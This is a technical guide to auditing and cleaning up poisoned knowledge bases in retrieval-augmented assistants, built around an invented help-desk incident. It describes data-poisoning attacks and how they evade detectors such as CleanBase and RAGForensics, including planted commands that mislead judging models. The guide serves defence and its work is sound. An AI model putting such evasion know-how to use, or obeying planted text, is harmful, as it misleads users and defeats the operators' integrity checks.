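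Reconciliation cannot find a false page that is still live at its source. For example, a policy page that an insider made up would match both its record and the repository, so somebody has to judge its content.

### Why random sampling finds little

Reading a random sample seems a natural way to do this. Suppose an index has *N* chunks, *M* of them planted, and the auditor reads *n* chosen at random. The chance that a given planted chunk is outside the sample is (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it is, the chance that the next one is outside too is (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The chance of missing all of them is the product of these *M* fractions. When *M* is small, each fraction is almost exactly 1 − *f*, where *f* = *n*/*N* is the share of the index in the sample, so

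chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*M*.

With five planted chunks among 500,000, a 1% sample gives 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. To find the sample needed for a chance *P*, solve for *f*:

*f* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*M*).

For a 95% chance, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45% of the index.

| Planted chunks | Chance that a 1% sample includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% of the index |
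| 5 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 5.8% |

At one minute per chunk, reading the 1% sample would take the hypothetical help desk 83 hours, and reading 45% of the index would take one person more than two years. These figures apply only if the reader recognises every planted passage. A reader who recognises only half of them would need to read 90% of the index.

Sampling is much better at estimating how common something is. If the auditor of the invented index did not know how many chunks lacked provenance, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 18, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.8%, which is precise enough to plan the clean-up. A database that can filter on an empty field will give the exact number, so sampling is most useful for questions that need human judgment, such as whether the named author wrote the page.

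### Choosing what to read

An auditor of the invented help desk can do far better by starting from its 50 sensitive questions. The search returns five chunks for each question, or at most 250 in total. One person can read them in about four hours, less than 5% of the time needed for the 1% sample. The auditor then has read everything the model receives when customers ask those questions in those words. Searching with several wordings of each question widens the coverage.

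The auditor should pay most attention to any of these chunks that is the only source for an answer. A program can find such chunks by removing one chunk at a time from the prompt and asking the question again. If removing a chunk changes the answer to the invented question about returns, a person should check that chunk against a document outside the index, such as the signed terms of sale.

It is also worth checking for hubs, which are chunks that turn up for many unrelated questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues at Cisco, 2026) describes a scanner that runs thousands of searches and counts how often each chunk comes up. It compares each count with the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort an average. Among about 5,000 financial texts, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores.

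The auditor should scan each subject separately as well as the whole index. In one test by Habler and colleagues, the general scan found none of ten planted hubs that each targeted one subject, because 15 harmless hubs took all the top positions. A scan using only that subject's questions found all ten. Habler and colleagues also acknowledge that their scanner can miss planted items that seldom appear in search results. For example, a false page about the return limit appears only for questions about returns, so it may never stand out as a hub.

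The auditor can also search the whole index for tight groups. The earlier evidence for this method came from a test with eight documents, but *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six collections, some with millions of documents. The program links each document to the ten most similar ones and keeps only links whose similarity is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average for all links. It then flags any three or more documents that are all linked to each other. Because it searches the whole knowledge base, it can find pages that an attacker added months apart.

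On average, CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.9% of clean documents and missed 5.7% of the texts from the standard PoisonedRAG attack. It missed 34.2% when the attacker knew the embedding model and tuned each text to the question. An attacker who also knew about CleanBase and made the planted texts less alike hid 96.1% of them. That attack succeeded for 37% of the questions, compared with 49% for the undisguised version without a defence, so evading detection made it modestly less effective. One or two planted documents can't form a group of three, so CleanBase offers no protection against attacks that need only one.

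CleanBase's detection rate also depends heavily on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the standard PoisonedRAG texts with one model and 92.6% with another. An operator should therefore test the method with a few harmless, similar pages before relying on it.

Jin and colleagues deleted every flagged document, and the search worked almost as well as before because their collections repeated most facts. But a company may state a rule only once, so a person should review flagged documents before anyone deletes them. For the invented help desk, reviewing 1.9% of 125,000 documents, or 2,375, would take almost 200 hours at five minutes each. The auditor could start with groups that take more than one of the top five places for a sensitive question.

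The auditor should also compare the whole index with trusted documents. Patil estimates that the claim check takes 7 milliseconds per document, so this would take the invented help desk about 15 minutes. Many contradictions will have innocent causes. *RAGStress* (2026) lists outdated values left in place after a policy change, typing and scanning errors, accumulated old versions, and sources that disagree.

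Finding no contradictions is weak evidence that an index is sound, because a program can compare only the values it extracts. In *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), the corpus with by far the lowest integrity score, 0.23, had no detected conflicts, while another corpus that scored 0.81 or 0.82 had some.

The provenance records also make it easy to select two other groups. For pages edited recently after a year without changes, the auditor should compare the new version with the previous one line by line. Material that predates the current checks should go through them now. The instruction detector in the Chalmers thesis would take about 17 hours to check the invented help desk's 500,000 chunks, and its 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms, so the auditor should start with chunks that outsiders wrote.

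### Asking the same questions every week

A probe query is a fixed question with a known correct answer that a program runs regularly to detect changes. The invented help desk can use the 200 questions it already uses to test new batches. For each question, staff store the correct answer, the document it should come from, and the identifiers and hashes of the chunks that the search currently returns. The correct answer has to come from outside the index, because otherwise a page that is already false would become the standard. Questions should use customers' wording, and some should stay confidential so that an attacker cannot avoid them all.

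Comparing answers alone is unreliable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, put 400 questions to a system twice with a small web index and twice with a much larger one. Answers from the two indexes differed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons. However, answers from the same index differed in 10.9%, so only about half of the apparent change came from the new documents. In general,

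change due to the index = disagreement between indexes − average disagreement within each index.

At that rate, about 22 of the invented help desk's 200 probes would get a different answer from one run to the next even if nothing were wrong. Answers to policy questions may well vary less than answers to general-knowledge questions, so the operator should measure the rate by running the probes several times on an unchanged index. The operator should also compare the answers by meaning or key figure, because when Ning compared the exact wording, 74.8% of the answers differed even with the same index.

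A better rule is to ask each question twice in every run and raise an alarm when the two old answers agree with each other, the two new answers agree with each other, and the new answers differ from the old. In Ning's experiment, the answers to 40 of the 400 questions changed in this way, but average accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points because improvements largely cancelled out errors. An operator who looks only at the average could therefore miss a planted answer. The rule can also miss a planted chunk that changes the answer only some of the time, which is one reason to compare the retrieved chunks too.

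The chunks can also reveal an attack before it affects any answer. If a planted ticket enters fifth place for the question about returns, the model may still answer "30 days" today and "90 days" after the next model update. The combination of chunks and answer narrows down the cause:

| Retrieved chunks | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same chunks with the same text, but a different answer | A new model or prompt, or random variation | Ask again with the previous model and prompt |
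| The same identifiers with different text | An edit | Compare the text with its record and last approved version |
| A chunk that is new to the index | New material, whether legitimate or planted | Read the chunk and check its source |
| A different selection of old chunks | A new embedding model or search setting, or the loss of a chunk that used to rank | Search again with the old settings, and look for missing chunks |

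The second and third cases call for investigation even if the answer is still correct.

Updating the embedding model changes many results at once, which could hide a planted chunk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the version in each chunk's record shows which documents the operator has to process again. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes running two indexes during the change as one of the usual strategies. The operator can then stop adding new documents, run the probe queries on both indexes, and attribute any difference to the update. If the language model is changing too, testing the old and new models with each index separates the two effects. *RAGOps* (2025) recommends repeating tests after a change to the model, the chunking or the embeddings.

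Most probe queries should remain usable for a long time. *Still Fresh?* (2026) found that 202 of 203 questions about programming tools still had supporting documents in a later version of the collection. But the correct answers can change, and prices and policies probably change more often than programming documentation. When a correct answer changes, a second person should approve the new one, because an insider who can edit both the policy and the probe could make a false limit look correct.

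Probe queries can also miss true documents that the search has stopped returning. In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues at JPMorgan (2026) addressed this by having a language model list the topics an answer covers and search for relevant topics that are missing. They tried it on 400 questions from two live systems. The method takes 250 to 500 model calls per question, so they recommend running it on a sample of questions before changing the index or embedding model. Their program discards documents that contradict the answer, but an auditor looking for planted text, or for a true passage that planted text has displaced, should keep and read them.

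### When the baseline is already poisoned

Several of these methods compare a document with the rest of the index, so they assume that most of the index is sound. Patil tested what happens when it isn't by planting false documents in RAGShield's trusted baseline before starting its checks.

| Share of the baseline already poisoned | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 0% | 0% to 5.2% |
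| 5% | 5.7% | 2.2% to 13.8% |
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 12.9% | 6.9% to 22.7% |

Patil attributes the levelling-off near 13% to the checks that depend less on the baseline. The widths of the intervals imply about 70 attempts at each level, with 0, 4 and 9 successes. The increase in successes by the 10% level is therefore fairly clear, but the data cannot show whether the protection starts to fail at 1%, 2% or 5%.

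The result does not justify tolerating 2% planted documents across a whole index, because what matters is their share among documents on the same subject. The number of planted documents at each level implies a baseline of only about 225 documents, so 2% was four documents. In the invented index, 2% would be 10,000 chunks, far more than any attacker needs. Five false chunks about returns would be 0.001% of that index, yet they could be most of what it contains on the return limit, and a new false page would then seem to agree with the existing evidence.

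Habler and colleagues' scanner weakens in a similar way, but only when planted hubs make up a large share of the collection. It separated them from normal items perfectly when they made up 2% or less. At 30%, its average score fell to 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Taking over an index, and when to rebuild it

An operator who inherits an index without reliable records has no clean baseline at all, and has to build one from a small core:

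1. Stop all writes and save a copy of the index and its logs as evidence.
2. Reconcile every chunk, and hide those that have no live source until someone has examined them.
3. Choose the questions for which a false answer would be most harmful, and confirm their answers with the people responsible, using contracts or other documents from outside the index.
4. Compare the remaining chunks with these confirmed answers, and read the ones that disagree.
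5. Write new provenance records that give the date of the audit and what it checked.
6. Only then calculate the normal ranges for similarity, volume and other measures.

Fixing the hashes of an inherited index before this work is finished would preserve any false text along with the rest.

Sometimes it is better to build a new index from the sources. This removes anything that entered the old one directly, including edited chunks and leftovers, but it brings back every false page that is still live at its source. A rebuild therefore makes sense when the sources are more trustworthy than the index. Four situations justify one:

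- An unauthorised person could have written to the database, and the logs do not show what they did.
- So many chunks lack records that tracing them would take longer than ingesting the documents again.
- The operator added a deletion policy too late. Microsoft suggests a new index in this case, because documents deleted earlier remain even after a reset.
- A new embedding model means processing everything again anyway.

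The hypothetical help desk may be in the first situation, because the administrator key from its pilot worked for months. If the logs from that period are incomplete, the company should rebuild the index.

The main expense of a rebuild is human review, not computing time. If old documents needed review as often as new ones do (85 in every 1,000), the hypothetical rebuild would require 10,625 reviews, or about 885 hours. The company could ingest policies and the sources of sensitive answers first, and keep flagged documents in quarantine until someone reads them. Staff should build the new index alongside the old one, run the probe queries on both, and investigate any differences before switching.

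### How often to audit

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a widely used security guide, recommends regular audits for hidden code and poisoning but gives no frequency. No one seems to have published an audit for planted documents in a company's live knowledge base. The JPMorgan work used live systems, but its purpose was to find missing information.

The closest thing to a published audit is Habler and colleagues' scan of one million real web passages from MS MARCO, a public search collection. No passage scored above 10, while their planted hubs had scored 13 to 17 in much smaller collections. They treated the 1,000 highest-scoring passages as false alarms because of these scores, and assumed the collection was clean. Nobody knows how often real knowledge bases contain planted text, so operators have to decide how often to audit based on the harm that a delay in finding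 it could cause.

If an audit runs every *T* days, a planted chunk that only this audit can find stays in the index for *T*/2 days on average. If the invented help desk gets 12 questions an hour about returns, day and night, a false limit would affect an average of about 144 answers with a daily audit, 1,008 with a weekly one and 4,320 with a monthly one. Automatic comparisons take little staff time, so they can run often. Glean suggests a full comparison with the source every night or every week.

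| Interval | Audit in the invented deployment |
|---|---|
| Daily | Compare every chunk with its record; reconcile the policy repository with its source; ask the 50 sensitive probe queries |
| Weekly | Reconcile the wiki and supplier pages; ask all 200 probe queries; scan for hubs by subject |
| Monthly | Reconcile closed tickets; review recent edits to old pages; run the claim check on the whole index |
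| Quarterly | Read the chunks behind the 50 sensitive questions; look for tight groups; run new checks on old material; verify 300 random provenance records by hand |
| Yearly | Build a trial index from the sources and compare it with the live one |

The policy repository comes first because its documents influence the answers most, and supplier pages come before tickets because outsiders can change them at any time. Closed tickets rarely change at the source, and the daily comparison with their records would reveal an edit inside the index. At one minute per item, the quarterly reading of 250 chunks and 300 records takes about nine hours, not counting the groups and flags that need review.

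Some events call for an immediate audit. After a leaked write key or a newly disclosed database flaw, staff should reconcile every collection the attacker could have reached, starting from the earliest date the attack was possible. When a supplier's domain changes hands, they should fetch all the supplier's pages again and read what has changed. A new connector needs its first full reconciliation within a day, so that staff know what it copies before customers receive answers from it.

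## Tracing a bad answer to its source and removing it

Audits and probe queries find some planted documents, but the first sign of one is often a complaint from a user who acted on a wrong answer. Staff then have to trace that answer to the text behind it and find whatever else the same attacker planted.

Suppose the help desk keeps the logs and provenance records described earlier but has not yet set up batch alarms for its wiki or daily probe queries. Someone steals a contractor's wiki password and publishes six false pages. The claim check misses four because they give the return limit in words rather than digits, and the other two because its registry holds no telephone numbers.

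| Time | Event (invented deployment) |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:20 | Someone logs in to the contractor's account from an unfamiliar address |
| 10:04 | Four pages that give a 90-day return limit become searchable |
| 15:04 | Two pages with a false telephone number for refunds become searchable |
| Tuesday 11:20 | A customer complains that the shop refused a return after 45 days, although the assistant had promised 90 |
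| 11:24 | Staff copy the log entry for that answer |
| 11:32 | Tests show that three chunks each produce the false limit |
| 11:36 | Staff hide the three pages those chunks came from |
| 11:50 | Staff block the account and hide all nine pages it has published since Monday 09:20 |
| 12:15 | The company warns customers who received the false telephone number |
| 13:30 | The contractor identifies three of the nine pages as genuine, and staff release them |
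| 14:10 | Staff delete the six false pages from the wiki, then from the index, and record tombstones |
| 15:10 | The hourly wiki run ends, and none of the six pages has returned |
| 16:00 | Staff test a restore from Monday night's backup |

### What the logs must already contain

Staff first copy the log entry and suspend the automatic deletion of old logs. They need the original entry because the index changes every hour, so repeating Monday's search on Tuesday may not return the same top five results. Each later step also depends on records the operator made before the attack.

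| Step | What the operator must have recorded |
|---|---|
| Identify the chunks | For each answer: the time, the user's question, the rewritten search query, and the identifiers, hashes and order of the chunks |
| Test which chunk was the cause | The text of each chunk at the time, the conversation, the model version, the prompt and the settings |
| Follow the lineage | The provenance record of each chunk |
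| Contain | A visibility status for each item, and fields that select items by source, batch or author |
| Search for siblings | Ingestion logs, and the login logs of the source systems |
| Delete and restore | A list of every backup, replica, cache and export, with the date each one expires |
| Tell those affected | A link from each answer to a customer or session |

The logs have to be kept for longer than a complaint can take to arrive. A customer who believes the return limit is 90 days may return an item on day 89, when a log kept for only 30 days would already be gone. Customers' names can be stored in a separate, more restricted table.

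If a false answer could quickly hurt someone, staff should hide the suspected chunks before testing them. Hiding the chunks preserves evidence that deletion might destroy.

### Testing which chunks caused the answer

The log entry in the invented incident lists five chunks: three from the contractor's pages, one with the true 30-day limit, and one with packing advice. A chunk can be in the prompt without causing the answer, so staff ask the question again with the same model, settings and conversation, and change only the chunks.

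Five chunks allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the one with no chunks. Because a model's answers vary, staff run each combination three times. At 1.3 seconds per answer, the 96 runs take about two minutes. Twenty chunks would allow over a million combinations, so staff on a larger system have to limit themselves to testing each chunk alone, leaving each one out in turn, and asking once with no chunks.

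| Cause | Chunk alone in the prompt | Chunk left out | No chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false chunk | Wrong answer | Error disappears | Error disappears |
| Several chunks with the same false claim | Each gives the wrong answer | Error remains | Error disappears |
| Two chunks that work only together | Neither gives the wrong answer | Error disappears without either one | Error disappears |
| The model's own memory | Varies | Error usually remains | Wrong answer |

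The incident follows the second pattern. Leaving out one chunk at a time would have made all three look harmless, because the system would still have answered "90 days" from the other two.

The test finds the chunk that caused an answer, but that chunk may be accurate. If the company did give business customers 90 days, for example, the model might have misapplied that rule to a private customer. A person therefore has to compare the chunk with the policy before calling it false.

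### Two automated tracing methods

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which has a language model judge one chunk at a time. The model receives the question, the reported answer and the chunk, and decides whether the chunk is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The program sets aside every chunk the model flags and searches again without them. It stops when the model has cleared *k* chunks.

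In tests on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Prompting the answering model to identify the texts it had used was much less reliable, and missed 17% to 33% of the planted texts from the two PoisonedRAG attacks.

Much of the same team then developed RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, present as a way to trace planted texts that RAGForensics misses. It works in three stages:

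1. **Set the range.** The program ranks the index by similarity to the question and divides it into groups of *k* chunks. It answers the question from each group alone, starting at the top, and stops when only half of the groups so far have reproduced the wrong answer.
2. **Score each chunk in the range.** The score is (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃)/3. Here *z*₁ is the chunk's similarity to the question, *z*₂ is how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the chunk, and *z*₃ is how well it can predict the wrong answer. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average for the range.
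3. **Split the chunks.** A clustering program divides them into two groups by score and flags the higher-scoring group.

In the invented incident, the fourth false page about returns ranks seventh, so it is missing from the customer's log entry. RAGOrigin would probably find it. The first two groups of five chunks would both produce the answer "90 days" and the next two would not, so the search would cover 20 chunks. When the RAGOrigin team restricted the method to the top five results, it missed 35% to 80% of the planted texts in six of nine attacks, probably because splitting five chunks into two groups always labels some of them innocent, even if all five are planted.

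The main comparison used five datasets, with 100 wrong answers for each attack. RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean ones. RAGForensics did nearly as well on the five attacks that plant a false answer. On the four that make the assistant refuse to answer, it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, because commands in those texts misled the judging model. After the team deleted the texts RAGForensics found, these four attacks still succeeded for 55% to 97% of the questions across the five datasets. With RAGOrigin, no attack succeeded for more than 1%. RAGOrigin's own developers produced its near-perfect figures, though they are hardly rivals trying to discredit RAGForensics.

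RAGOrigin took 1.3 to 2.2 seconds per report on eight data-centre GPUs, and its calls to GPT-4o-mini cost at most $0.0004. RAGForensics took about as long and cost about as much. A scoring model with half a billion parameters worked almost as well, so a company could probably use much less hardware.

### When tracing fails

RAGForensics may fail when planted texts mislead only in combination. One page might say that outlet orders have a 90-day limit, and another that the company now treats every order as an outlet order. Neither page alone gives a 90-day limit for ordinary orders, so a model that checks each page separately could miss both. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the planted texts in an attack of this kind, but each of those texts began with the target question, which raised the text's score. Testing combinations of chunks would expose both pages.

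If a wrong answer comes from the model's own memory, there is no false chunk behind it. RAGOrigin's clustering would still flag at least one chunk, because one of its two groups always scores higher. Staff should therefore first ask the model the question without any documents. This test identified 97% of such errors in the team's experiments.

With RAGForensics, the team instead deletes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion may be wrong if the tracing missed some planted texts. In the four refusal attacks, most of the planted texts remained after the deletion, so the attacker's result usually did too, and staff following this rule would have blamed the model.

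An attacker can also exploit the complaints procedure. If someone reports the correct answer "30 days" as wrong, both methods would trace it to the true policy page, as designed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for RAGOrigin and recommend human verification. Staff need to confirm that the reported answer is false before hiding its source.

Neither method covers attacks that aim to cause random errors rather than a particular answer, and RAGOrigin's developers leave conversations with several turns to future work. Both methods also start from a single question, and a search about the return limit would never retrieve the two invented pages with the false telephone number. Staff have to find those pages through the provenance records.

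### How much to hide

The records of the three chunks lead to the same author, the contractor. The wiki's login log shows the unfamiliar address, and a search for that address finds no other account.

Until 11:50, staff had hidden only the three pages listed in the log entry. Hiding them moved the fourth false page from seventh place to fourth, inside the top five. For another 14 minutes, the assistant kept promising 90 days, to about three more customers.

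Let *p* be the chance that a document is false, *h* the harm of leaving a false document visible, and *c* the harm of hiding a genuine one. Leaving it visible has an expected harm of *ph*, and hiding it (1 − *p*)*c*. Hiding is better when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If a false page does 20 times as much harm as a missing genuine one, staff should hide any page with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being false. Every page from the stolen account since Monday 09:20 is well above that threshold. The other employees' pages in the same batches fall below it because nothing connects them to the theft.

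| Scope (invented deployment) | Pages hidden | False pages hidden, of six | Genuine pages hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of the three chunks in the log entry | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The 10:00 batch | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Everything from the account since the theft | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| The whole wiki | 25,000 | 6 | 24,994 |

The right scope is therefore the narrowest one that covers everything the evidence makes suspect. If the thief had stolen the wiki ingester's credential instead, any page written with it since the theft could be false, and staff would have to hide about 220 pages.

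In their revocation experiment, Xu and colleagues, who designed the deadline policy for unchecked documents, compared hiding material by source, by batch and by item. Each method caught all the planted material, but the clean material removed with it fell from about 83% by source to 43% by batch and 0% by item.

The result for single items assumes that the operator knows exactly which ones are false, but staff rarely know this in the first hour. The other two percentages depend on how much clean material shared a source or batch with the planted items in that workload. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend hiding a whole source if its publisher or credential is compromised, a batch if one ingestion run is suspect, and single items only if the problem is localised and the lineage is reliable.

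Staff can reverse hiding within minutes, so they can reasonably hide a broad set of pages at first and restore each one as they clear it. They should delete a page only after a person has confirmed it.

### Why a hidden document can come back

Containment stops searches from returning a chunk but leaves it in storage. As with expired documents, containment may not take effect immediately if the database does the filtering. When Xu and colleagues tested this in Milvus Lite, a small version of Milvus, 29% to 48% of searches run immediately after revocation still returned revoked items.

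Deleting the chunk from the live index doesn't remove every copy either.

| Remaining copy | How the false text returns | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cache | The system reuses a stored answer without searching | Delete cached answers that rest on a revoked chunk |
| Replica | A copy of the index has missed the change | Search each replica directly |
| Snapshot | A restore brings back the index as it was that day | Remove revoked items before opening the index to users |
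| Export | Someone loads an old copy into another system | Notify the owner of each export |
| Source system | The next synchronisation fetches the page again | Delete or correct the page at the source first |
| Derived text | A ticket or an agent's note repeats the false answer | Follow the parent field, and search for the claim |

If staff had deleted the six pages from the invented index but left them in the wiki, the hourly synchronisation would have ingested them again, possibly under new identifiers. Staff should therefore hide a page in the index, remove it at the source, and only then delete its chunks. They should also keep one copy as evidence in a place that no connector reads.

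Text derived from a bad answer is easy to overlook. In the invented incident, two support agents had copied the assistant's answer into ticket resolutions. The claim check quarantined both resolutions, but only because the limit was written in digits.

Researchers have paid little attention to cleaning up poisoned knowledge bases. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 works on the security of these systems. Of these, 42 dealt mainly with attacks that poison the knowledge base, and only four dealt mainly with defending it through integrity, provenance and repair. One of the four is D-RAG, in which experts vote on whether to admit documents. The counts are only a rough guide because the 135 works are an expert selection from a larger set.

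### Tombstones and restore tests

A tombstone is a small record that remains after a deletion and stops the deleted item from returning. Every program that adds documents to an index has to check the list of tombstones, including those that restore backups or rebuild the index. Each one should hold:

- the document's name, source address and version
- the hashes of its file and text, and the identifiers of its chunks
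- the reason, the date and the two people who approved the removal
- the date when the last copy that could contain it will expire

The ingestion program should refuse any document whose hash exactly matches a tombstone's. Changing one word is enough to evade that check, so the program should also quarantine new versions from the same address and close copies from elsewhere until a person decides whether to admit them. Blocking the address outright would also keep out a corrected page.

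The tombstone list must be stored outside the database it protects. Otherwise, restoring Monday's backup would also restore Monday's list, which has no tombstones for pages that staff deleted on Tuesday. The list also needs strict access control, since anyone who can add a tombstone can suppress a true document.

Tombstones have to last as long as any copy that staff could restore. If the invented company keeps backups for 35 days and one yearly export for 13 months, it needs them for at least 13 months. Xu and colleagues recommend tombstones for this purpose but did not test restoring or rebuilding an index, so operators should test it themselves:

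1. Publish a harmless page with a made-up word, and check that the assistant can find it.
2. Take a snapshot and an export, then delete the page and record its tombstone.
3. Restore the snapshot on an isolated server without the tombstones. The page should return, which proves that the test can detect a failure.
4. Apply the tombstones and search again by word, by identifier and on every replica. The page should be gone.
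5. Put the page back in the source system and run the normal synchronisation. The ingestion program should refuse it.
6. Ask the original question through the live assistant, in case a cache still holds the old answer.

In the invented incident, Monday night's backup contains all six false pages, because the theft happened that morning. Tuesday's test restores them on the isolated server, and applying the tombstones removes them again. Without the tombstone list, restoring the backup after a disk failure on Wednesday could have brought the false limit back a day after staff thought they had removed it.

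### Correcting the answer and telling those affected

Removing false text does not guarantee a correct answer. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the texts that RAGForensics had flagged, the attacks succeeded on at most 12% of questions, but the system answered only 40% to 84% of all questions correctly. In the other failures, the system may have lacked a good source, or the model may have misinterpreted the one it had.

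They raised the share to between 96% and 100% by adding a short correct passage for each question, with a marker instructing the model to prefer it. The test conditions were nearly ideal, since they had written the answers to the same questions they asked. The marker is also a risk, because an attacker who learned it could add it to a false page. It is safer to correct the official page and let the ranking favour its source.

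In the invented incident, the true policy was in the index throughout, so the answer was correct again from 11:50. If the attacker had edited the policy page itself, staff would have needed to restore the last approved version, and a second person would have had to approve the restoration, as with any other change.

To find everyone affected, staff search the log for answers whose prompts contained a revoked chunk. Searching the answers for "90 days" would miss replies that said "three months". In this invented example, the log lists 309 answers based partly on the false pages about returns, and 262 of those answers gave the false limit. Another 18 answers gave the false telephone number. Staff deal with those 18 first because the customers may be about to give their bank details to a fraudster. The company can contact customers who were logged in, but for anonymous visitors it can only post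 a notice on the help page. It also has to decide whether to honour the 90-day limit for people who relied on it.

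## Judging a deployment, and the gaps commonly left open

In the invented incident, the false pages stayed in the search results until a customer complained, because the help desk had no batch alarms for its wiki and no daily probe queries. An assessor should find such gaps before an attacker does. Policies and architecture diagrams are weak evidence, so the assessor should ask for exports from the running system and run tests that would fail if a control were missing.

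### What to ask for

| Control | Evidence to ask for | Test that would expose its absence | Answer that should not satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of write paths | Chunk counts by source, and today's list of accounts that can write | Count the chunks with no source or an unlisted one | "Everything goes through our pipeline" |
| Write permissions | Access settings exported from the database | Try to add, overwrite and delete a harmless chunk with the question-answering program's credential | "The database requires a login" |
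| Provenance records | Records for chunks that the assessor picks, including some of the oldest | Change a word in a test chunk and run the hash check | "We store the file name" |
| Document checks | The last month's refusals, with reasons | Submit a page with a hidden sentence and one with a wrong figure | "The model ignores instructions in documents" |
| Quarantine | For recent documents, the times of approval and first visibility | Stop the checker on a test system, add a document and search for it | "The checks take only a second" |
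| Batch monitoring | The normal range for each source, and what staff found after the last few alarms | Submit five nearly identical harmless pages | "We would notice a flood of documents" |
| Reconciliation | The latest list of mismatches, with a name beside each | Delete a harmless document at its source and search for it a day later | "The connector keeps everything in sync" |
| Tracing and removal | The chunks behind an answer from last month, and the report of the last restore test | Restore a backup on an isolated server and look for a page that staff had removed | "We can delete anything" |

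The assessor should choose the samples, because staff will naturally offer their best-kept records. The assessor should also ask for an explanation of any empty log. The invented help desk expects its checks to refer about 45 wiki pages, tickets and supplier pages to a person every day, so a month with no logged referrals would suggest that the checks have stopped running.

If a language model screens the documents, the assessor should also ask who can change its prompt. *Critical AI Security Guidelines* warns that an attacker who tampers with the model or prompt of a gatekeeping agent can get inappropriate material past it. The prompt needs the same protection as the database's write keys.

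Operators may also quote a detection rate from a product's brochure. Xu and colleagues surveyed research on secure RAG and found that few studies test a defence against an attacker who knows about it. The assessor should therefore ask which attacks the rate covers, whether the attacker knew about the defence, and how many clean documents from the operator's own sources the product flagged.

### A drill with a marked false document

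A deployment can have every control in the table and still admit a false document, perhaps because nobody reads the alarms. A drill tests the controls together. With permission, the assessor submits a harmless false document through each write path and records what happens and when.

1. Get written permission from the owners of the assistant and of each source, including any supplier whose website the drill will use. Someone with the authority to stop the drill should know the dates, but the staff who handle alarms should not.
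2. Invent a product for each route, with a name that appears nowhere else in the index. The name is the marker. The false statement can be a wrong battery life, and the page should contain no commands to the model and no real contact details.
3. For about half of the products, first publish an official page with the "correct" figure, and add the figure to the claim registry and a question about it to the probe queries. Without this preparation, those controls would have nothing to compare the false page with. Leave it out for the other products, because many real rules have only one source.
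4. Submit the false pages on different days, each from the least privileged account that can use the route.
5. Search for each marker every few minutes. Record when the page becomes searchable, when the first alert goes out and who receives it.
6. After seven days, report any page that nobody has noticed, as a customer would, and time the removal.
7. Check the replicas and caches, run the next synchronisation and restore a backup. Finally, remove the official pages, registry entries and probe queries too.

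Customers won't ask about a lamp that doesn't exist, but a page about it could still appear in the results for a general question about batteries. Before submitting each page, the assessor should compare it with the list of common questions and reword it if it would rank in the top five results for any of them. The drill should stop if a marker appears in an answer to a real customer.

A scorecard for the hypothetical help desk might look like this:

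| Route (invented deployment) | Admitted? | Searchable after | First alert | Time from report to hiding | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page, from an editor's account | No, the second person refused it | Never | 3 hours, to the policy owner | Not needed | No |
| Wiki price table that policy pages import | Yes | 40 minutes | 21 hours, to the help-desk manager, from a daily probe query | 15 minutes | No |
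| Wiki page, from a contractor's account | Yes | 35 minutes | None in seven days | 25 minutes | Yes, at the next synchronisation |
| Customer ticket | No, the claim check quarantined it | Never | 16 hours, to a support agent | Not needed | No |
| Supplier's test page | Yes | 50 minutes | 4 days, to the crawler's owner, from a weekly probe query | 5 hours | No |
| Direct write with the old pilot key | No, the key no longer works | Never | None | Not needed | No |

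How long a page was searchable gives an idea of the harm a real attack could do. The contractor's page was searchable for 167 hours and 50 minutes. At 12 questions an hour, the invented rate for returns, a false return limit could have affected about 2,000 answers. The figures are about 1,200 for the supplier page and about 250 for the price table.

Each failure in the invented scorecard has a specific repair. The company required a second person to approve changes to the imported price table, but the ingester applied that rule only to edits of the policy pages themselves. The contractor's page came back because staff deleted it from the index but left it in the wiki. The old key failed, as it should, but nobody learned that someone had tried to use it. Any attempt to use a revoked key should trigger an alarm, because such a key has almost no legitimate use.

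A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. One admitted page proves that a gap exists, but a control that stops only half of all false pages will still pass a single trial half the time. An assessor would need 29 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that a route stops at least 90% of false pages, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%. Repeating the drill every quarter with different wording is more practical and also shows whether response times are improving.

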